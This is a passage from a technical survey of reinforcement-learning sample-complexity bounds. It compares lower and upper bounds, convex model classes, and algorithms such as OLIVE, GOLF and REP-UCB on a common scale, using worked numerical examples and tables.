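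Let K be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between one episode in any model and one episode in some fixed reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that uses fewer than

(log N(2ε) − 2) / (2K)

episodes has a loss of at least ε with probability at least 1/2 in some model. In the other direction, about N(ε/2)/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithms. To see why, draw about N(ε/2) policies from the best distribution p. One of them is probably within ε/2 of the best, and the learner can find a good one by testing them separately.

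For bandits with Gaussian noise, K is at most 1/2, and the two bounds imply that a class of reward functions is learnable exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. For some classes of noiseless bandits, however, the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether the class is learnable, according to a result of Hanneke and Yang that Chen and colleagues cite.

The answer is much less precise about the number of samples, because the upper bound contains N and the lower bound contains log N. For a lock with 20 steps, two actions and a noisy final reward, log N is 13.9, while N/ε² is about 100 million at ε = 0.1. Neither bound can be improved in terms of N alone, since the bandit with A actions needs about as many samples as the upper bound, and the linear bandit needs a number only polynomial in log N.

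Outside bandits, K may be infinite, which makes the lower bound vacuous. Sun and colleagues give an example in which each wrong action leaves a visible X in the final state. With 20 variables, N is about a million, but one episode reveals the whole hidden sequence.

### Convex classes, and why most reinforcement learning classes are not convex

Combining both measures gives a sharper result. Let T_dec be the number of episodes for which the coefficient falls to ε at radius √(1/T). Chen and colleagues work with average regret, and their bounds on the number of episodes needed to bring it below ε are, up to constants and logarithms,

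max( T_dec(M), log N(2ε)/K ) ≤ T ≤ T_dec(co(M))·log N(ε/2).

Here co(M) is the convex hull of the class, which contains every mixture of its models. If the class is convex, it equals its own hull. If K is also bounded, the lower bound is the maximum of two quantities and the upper bound is their product, so the upper bound is at most about the square of the lower bound. The theorem also requires the coefficient to shrink no faster than roughly in proportion to the radius.

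For convex classes, this closes the gap up to a polynomial factor, and log|M| no longer appears. For example, in bandits whose reward is a concave function of d variables, the log class size is exponential in d, while log N is at most of order d. But a factor can still be missing. For the linear bandit, the maximum is only d/ε², and Chen and colleagues need a separate calculation that tracks the information gained over all T rounds to get d²/ε².

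The mixture of two models is an environment that picks one of them at random at the start of every episode. In a one-step problem with arbitrary reward distributions, the mixture is another bandit, with averaged reward distributions. With more steps, the mixture usually violates the Markov condition. For example, suppose there are two steps with one state each, and one model gives reward 1/2 at both steps while the other always gives 0. The mixture gives reward 1/2 at both steps or at neither, so the second reward depends on the first even though the state is the same. No Markov environment with these states can produce this dependence, so a class of Markov environments generally doesn't contain its mixtures.

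Adding the mixtures can make the problem exponentially harder. Suppose a class consists of locks with two visible states at each step, labelled 0 and 1, and each model specifies which label marks the good state. Every such environment is small, and at the tabular rate it takes on the order of 8,000 episodes to learn with two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1. In an equal mixture of all the labellings, the labels are random and carry no information about whether the last action was right. This mixture is the noisy lock with indistinguishable states, which takes on the order of A^H/ε², or 100 million, episodes to learn. The convex hull of this easy class therefore contains a hard one, and the upper bound in terms of co(M) is exponential in the horizon.

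Chen and colleagues show that, in general, log N cannot replace log|M| while the coefficient remains that of the original class. They cite a class of partially observed environments in which the number of episodes is not polynomial in T_dec(M) and log|Π| together. For a class that isn't convex, the bound must therefore use either the coefficient of the class with log|M| or the coefficient of its convex hull with log N. The coefficient itself can be as large as the number of models in the class, as in the case of a finite list of N arbitrary models, where the bound is linear in N.

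### Value functions and recent extensions

A learner with a value-function class can still use this theory by taking M to be the set of all environments consistent with some function in the class. This works well for lower bounds, such as those for linear Q⋆, but the upper bounds are usually loose because log|M| grows with the number of environments that fit the class, even when the differences between them are irrelevant. Measuring errors in predicted values instead of whole trajectories avoids this dependence on log|M|, but it discards information that may matter.

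*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) studies environments whose reward distribution can change between episodes. Part of its analysis uses coverability to show that when squared prediction errors are small on the policies already in use, the error in the value of a new policy is also small.

Two papers extend the Fano side of the theory but focus on rare bad outcomes rather than the log class size. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) proves versions of the interactive Fano and Le Cam methods that show explicitly how the loss grows as the permitted failure probability δ shrinks. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) assumes that the true model is drawn from a known prior and bounds the learner's average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes.

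## The bounds compared on one scale

Researchers often compare these theorems in a table with one formula per row. The formulas usually come from papers that measure reward, time and data differently, and most such tables omit the logarithm of the class size.

### What the published tables leave out

*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online list of results up to 2006, groups theorems by whether the learner has a single run of experience, runs with resets, or a generative model. This is sensible because a result for a generative model may have no online counterpart. For choosing a policy from a set, the problem that Kearns and colleagues studied, the list gives only the order A^T, where T is the horizon. It doesn't show that the method can handle an enormous policy class.

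Jiang and colleagues give a table of five settings where the Bellman rank is small, with the parameter that controls it in each. One is the predictive state representation, which models a partially observed system using observable quantities. The table lists its rank L as the parameter, but the formal result bounds the Bellman rank by L·A. OLIVE's bound contains M²·A, where M is the Bellman rank, so in this setting the bound grows with A³.

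Uehara and colleagues compare six algorithms for low-rank environments in a table that omits the log class size, although their theorem includes it. OLIVE and the witness-rank algorithm therefore have identical entries, d²·A/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). In the earlier example of the robot whose camera shows passing traffic, the log class size was 6.9 for OLIVE's class and about 69,000 for the model class.

The horizon factors are also on different scales. Uehara and colleagues replace H by 1/(1−γ) and warn that the results are not exactly comparable, and there are other differences. The table below shows the powers of the horizon as printed, next to the powers for finding a policy within ε of the best when total reward is at most 1.

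| Algorithm | Printed power of the horizon | Power on the common scale |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | 4 | 3 |
| Witness-rank algorithm | 4 | 3 |
| Bilinear classes (Du and colleagues) | 7 | 5 |
| FLAMBE | 22 | 32 |
| REP-UCB | 5 | 5 |

The theorems for OLIVE and the witness rank contain H³, so direct substitution gives a third power of the horizon. The seventh power for bilinear classes assumes a reward of up to 1 at every step. FLAMBE's 22nd power is for a model accurate to ε at each step, and a policy within ε of the best requires a more accurate model. REP-UCB and the bilinear-class bound have the same power of the horizon on the common scale, although REP-UCB's appears two powers lower before conversion.

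The sixth algorithm, MOFFLE, by Modi and colleagues, has the entry d⁶·A¹³/(ε²η⁵(1−γ)⁵), where η is the probability with which the learner can reach the hidden states. Uehara and colleagues note that 1/η can be as large as the square root of the number of hidden factors, which can be exponentially larger than the rank d.

Steier covers more settings and offers a template for nearly all the bounds in the survey:

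trajectories ≈ coverage × structure × poly(H) × log(1/δ) / ε².

The coverage factor is 1 for online access and grows when the learner has only a fixed dataset that misses important states. The structure factor is S·A in a small environment and d³ for linear functions of d known features. Steier calls the template an interpretive aid, not a theorem, and it helps identify which factor makes a bound large.

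The template omits the log class size, however, and Steier's list of suppressed logarithms doesn't include it. A contextual bandit has Bellman rank 1 and horizon 1, so the template gives log(1/δ)/ε². With 1,000 contexts, ten actions and a class containing every possible policy, the true rate is about 10,000 times larger. Steier's entry for Bellman rank also omits the number of actions, A. In a small environment with S states per step, the rank is at most S, so the entry gives a polynomial in S and H. But the learner needs at least on the order of S·A·H/ε² trajectories.

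In another table, Steier ranks the structural coefficients by generality and puts the Bellman-eluder dimension above the witness rank. But Jin and colleagues, who introduced the Bellman-eluder dimension, say it does not cover model classes with low witness rank. In Sun and colleagues' example with a hidden sequence of 20 actions, the witness rank is 1, while the Bellman-eluder dimension and the Bellman rank are both at least 2²⁰ − 1.

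### Converting rewards, regret and horizons

Converting a bound from per-step to total reward requires rescaling ε. For ten states, two actions, 20 steps and an error of a tenth of the range, the tabular rate is S·A·H³/ε² with ε = 2 on the per-step scale and S·A·H/ε² with ε = 0.1 on the total-reward scale. Both give 40,000 trajectories. Steier attributes one of the three factors of H to a union bound over the steps, but a union bound over H events adds only a factor of order log H.

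This conversion is exact only if no step's reward exceeds 1/H of the total. In a game that gives a reward of 1 at the end, the bound for per-step rewards still holds, but ε remains 0.1 and the formula gives 16 million. A bound of 40,000 then requires a proof that uses the limit on total reward directly.

A bound on regret becomes a sample complexity if the learner returns one of its K policies at random. GOLF's regret is of order H·√(d·K·β), where β is of the order of the log class size. Setting twice the average loss per episode equal to ε gives

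K = 4·H²·d·β / ε²

up to the constant in the regret bound. Each draw succeeds with probability at least 1/2, so five all miss with probability at most 1/32, and about 7,000 further trajectories measure the five policies to within 0.05 each. The extra confidence therefore costs little, and its cost doesn't depend on H, A or the class size.

The reverse conversion loses more. Suppose a learner explores for C/ε² episodes and then follows a policy within ε of the best. Its regret over K episodes can reach C/ε² + ε·K, which is of order C^(1/3)·K^(2/3) for the best choice of ε. Steier describes a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC, that avoids this loss. It limits, for every ε at once, the number N(ε) of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε below the best. Adding up the losses gives

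regret ≤ ∫ min{K, N(ε)} dε

where ε runs from 0 to 1. For N(ε) = C/ε² this is at most 2·√(C·K). With C = 10,000 and a billion episodes, the uniform guarantee limits regret to 6.3 million, while exploring first and then committing can cost 41 million.

For discounted rewards, the usual substitute for H is 1/(1−γ), the sum of all the discount weights. A discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20, but the first 20 steps contain only 64% of the total weight, and reaching 90% takes 45 steps. Using 45 in place of 20 multiplies a bound with H³ by about 11. It multiplies the 2^H bound for random play by 34 million, so the substitution is safe only for polynomial bounds. Discounted results also usually assume that the dynamics never change, which can remove a factor of the horizon from the bound.

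### Converting transitions and infinite classes

Some papers count individual steps rather than episodes. Jin and colleagues quote the tabular regret as √(H²·S·A·T), where T is the total number of steps. K episodes contain T = H·K steps, so the regret is √(H³·S·A·K), and the sample complexity in episodes scales with H³ rather than H².

One trajectory counts as H simulator calls, so the 805,000 calls for the class that presses a button in one state equal about 40,000 trajectories of 20 steps. This compares only the amount of data, because an online learner may be unable to collect the same transitions. An online learner may also use only part of each trajectory. REP-UCB keeps two transitions from each, so dividing its number of transitions by 20 would understate the number of trajectories by a factor of ten.

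For an infinite class, a covering number replaces the number of candidates. Take linear functions of ten features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1. Two weight vectors within η of each other give predictions within η, and at most (1 + 2/η)¹⁰ balls of radius η cover all the weight vectors. GOLF's theorem uses η = ε²/(H²·d), which is 2.5·10⁻⁶ for 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and d = 10. The logarithm is then

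10·log(1 + 2/η) ≈ 136

which corresponds to a finite class of about 10⁵⁹ functions.

With separate weights for each of the 20 steps, the logarithm for the whole class is about 2,700. Jin and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the whole class, but each of GOLF's tests involves only the functions for two neighbouring steps. A union bound over those pairs is enough, so the smaller figure is closer to what the proof requires.

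### The main theorems in one table

In the table, total reward is at most 1 and L is the logarithm of the class size. The columns for L, H and A show their factors in the upper bound, omitting other logarithmic factors.

| Method | Realizable class | Access | Structural coefficient | L | H | A | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | Online | None | L | A^H | A^H | Up to H·log A |
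| Separate tests | None | Online | None | L·e^L | None | None | Up to logarithms |
| BayesExp | Models | One run, no restarts | None | L·e^L | Sets length of each test | None | Up to logarithms |
| Trajectory trees | None | Generative model | Spanning capacity C | L | Through C | Through C | Up to H·L |
| POPLER | None | Online | C and sunflower sizes | L | H, and through C | Through C | No |
| BlockPSDP | Policies | Exploratory resets | Pushforward coefficient | L | Exponential in √H | Power of order √H | For √H in the exponent |
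| SimGolf | Value functions | Local resets | Coverability, squared | L | H⁵ | Through coverability | No |
| OLIVE | Value functions | Online | Bellman rank, squared | L | H³ | A | No |
| GOLF, Q-type | Value functions, complete | Online | Bellman-eluder dimension d | L | H² | Through d | In d, for linear functions |
| Witness-rank algorithm | Models | Online | Witness rank, squared | L | H³ | A | No |
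| REP-UCB | Models of low rank d | Online | d⁴ | L | H⁵ | A² | No |
| Likelihood version space, fixed dynamics | Models | Online | Eluder dimension d | L | log H | Through d | No |
| MVP, changing dynamics | All models on S states | Online | S | Within S·H | H | A | Up to logarithms |
| E2D | Models | Online | Decision-estimation coefficient | L | Through coefficient | Through coefficient | Up to L |

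The bounds for POPLER and SimGolf grow as 1/ε⁴, and the others grow as 1/ε². BayesExp's bound is measured in exploration phases because its learner never starts a new episode.

"Through" means that the coefficient can grow with H or A. The "realizable" column matters just as much when comparing rows. For example, GOLF's bound is smaller than OLIVE's partly because GOLF also requires completeness.

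### Random play and OLIVE on the same problem

With two actions, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and Bellman rank 10, the bound is 2^H·L/ε² for random play and 200·H³·L/ε² for OLIVE, ignoring constants and hidden logarithmic factors. L is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, so the common factor L/ε² is about 1,382.

| Horizon | Random play | OLIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 million | 276 million |
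| 20 | 1.45 billion | 2.21 billion |
| 21 | 2.90 billion | 2.56 billion |
| 30 | 1.48 trillion | 7.46 billion |
| 50 | 1.6·10¹⁸ | 34.5 billion |

OLIVE's bound becomes the smaller of the two at a horizon of 21 steps. Class size doesn't affect this crossover, since both bounds contain the same logarithm.

The number of candidates affects whether random play or OLIVE is worth using. With a million candidates, testing every policy separately, as Jia and colleagues describe, takes about 1.38 billion trajectories on the same scale, whatever the horizon. That is fewer than OLIVE needs from 18 steps on and fewer than random play needs from 20 steps on, so OLIVE never needs the fewest of the three. With a trillion candidates, OLIVE needs the fewest from 21 to 1,709 steps.

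These numbers do not predict how many trajectories a learner would need. At 20 steps, the sample sizes in OLIVE's theorem add up to about 4·10¹⁴, roughly 175,000 times the figure in the table. Part of this gap comes from a constant factor of 4,608 in the sample size for each round. The theorem also allows about 3,900 rounds, compared with 200 in the simplified formula, and its logarithm is about 27 instead of 13.8. Including the constants for random play raises its figure only about tenfold.

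Including the constants moves the crossover from 21 steps to 38. The shift is modest for such a large change because random play's bound doubles with every step. Raising the Bellman rank from 10 to 100 moves the simplified crossover only to 29 steps. We can therefore be much more confident that OLIVE's bound is eventually far smaller than we can be in any entry in the table.

Even when an upper bound includes every constant, fewer trajectories may be enough. For the same rank, horizon and accuracy, the lower bound of Jiang and colleagues is of order 40,000 trajectories, about 55,000 times smaller than OLIVE's simplified figure. The number needed in the worst case could lie anywhere between the two, and a particular environment may need fewer than the worst case.

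The comparison also fixes the Bellman rank at 10 as the horizon grows, but in the tree version of the combination lock the rank is 2^(H−1). With that rank, OLIVE's simplified bound at 21 steps is about 3·10¹⁹, while the bound for random play is about 3 billion.
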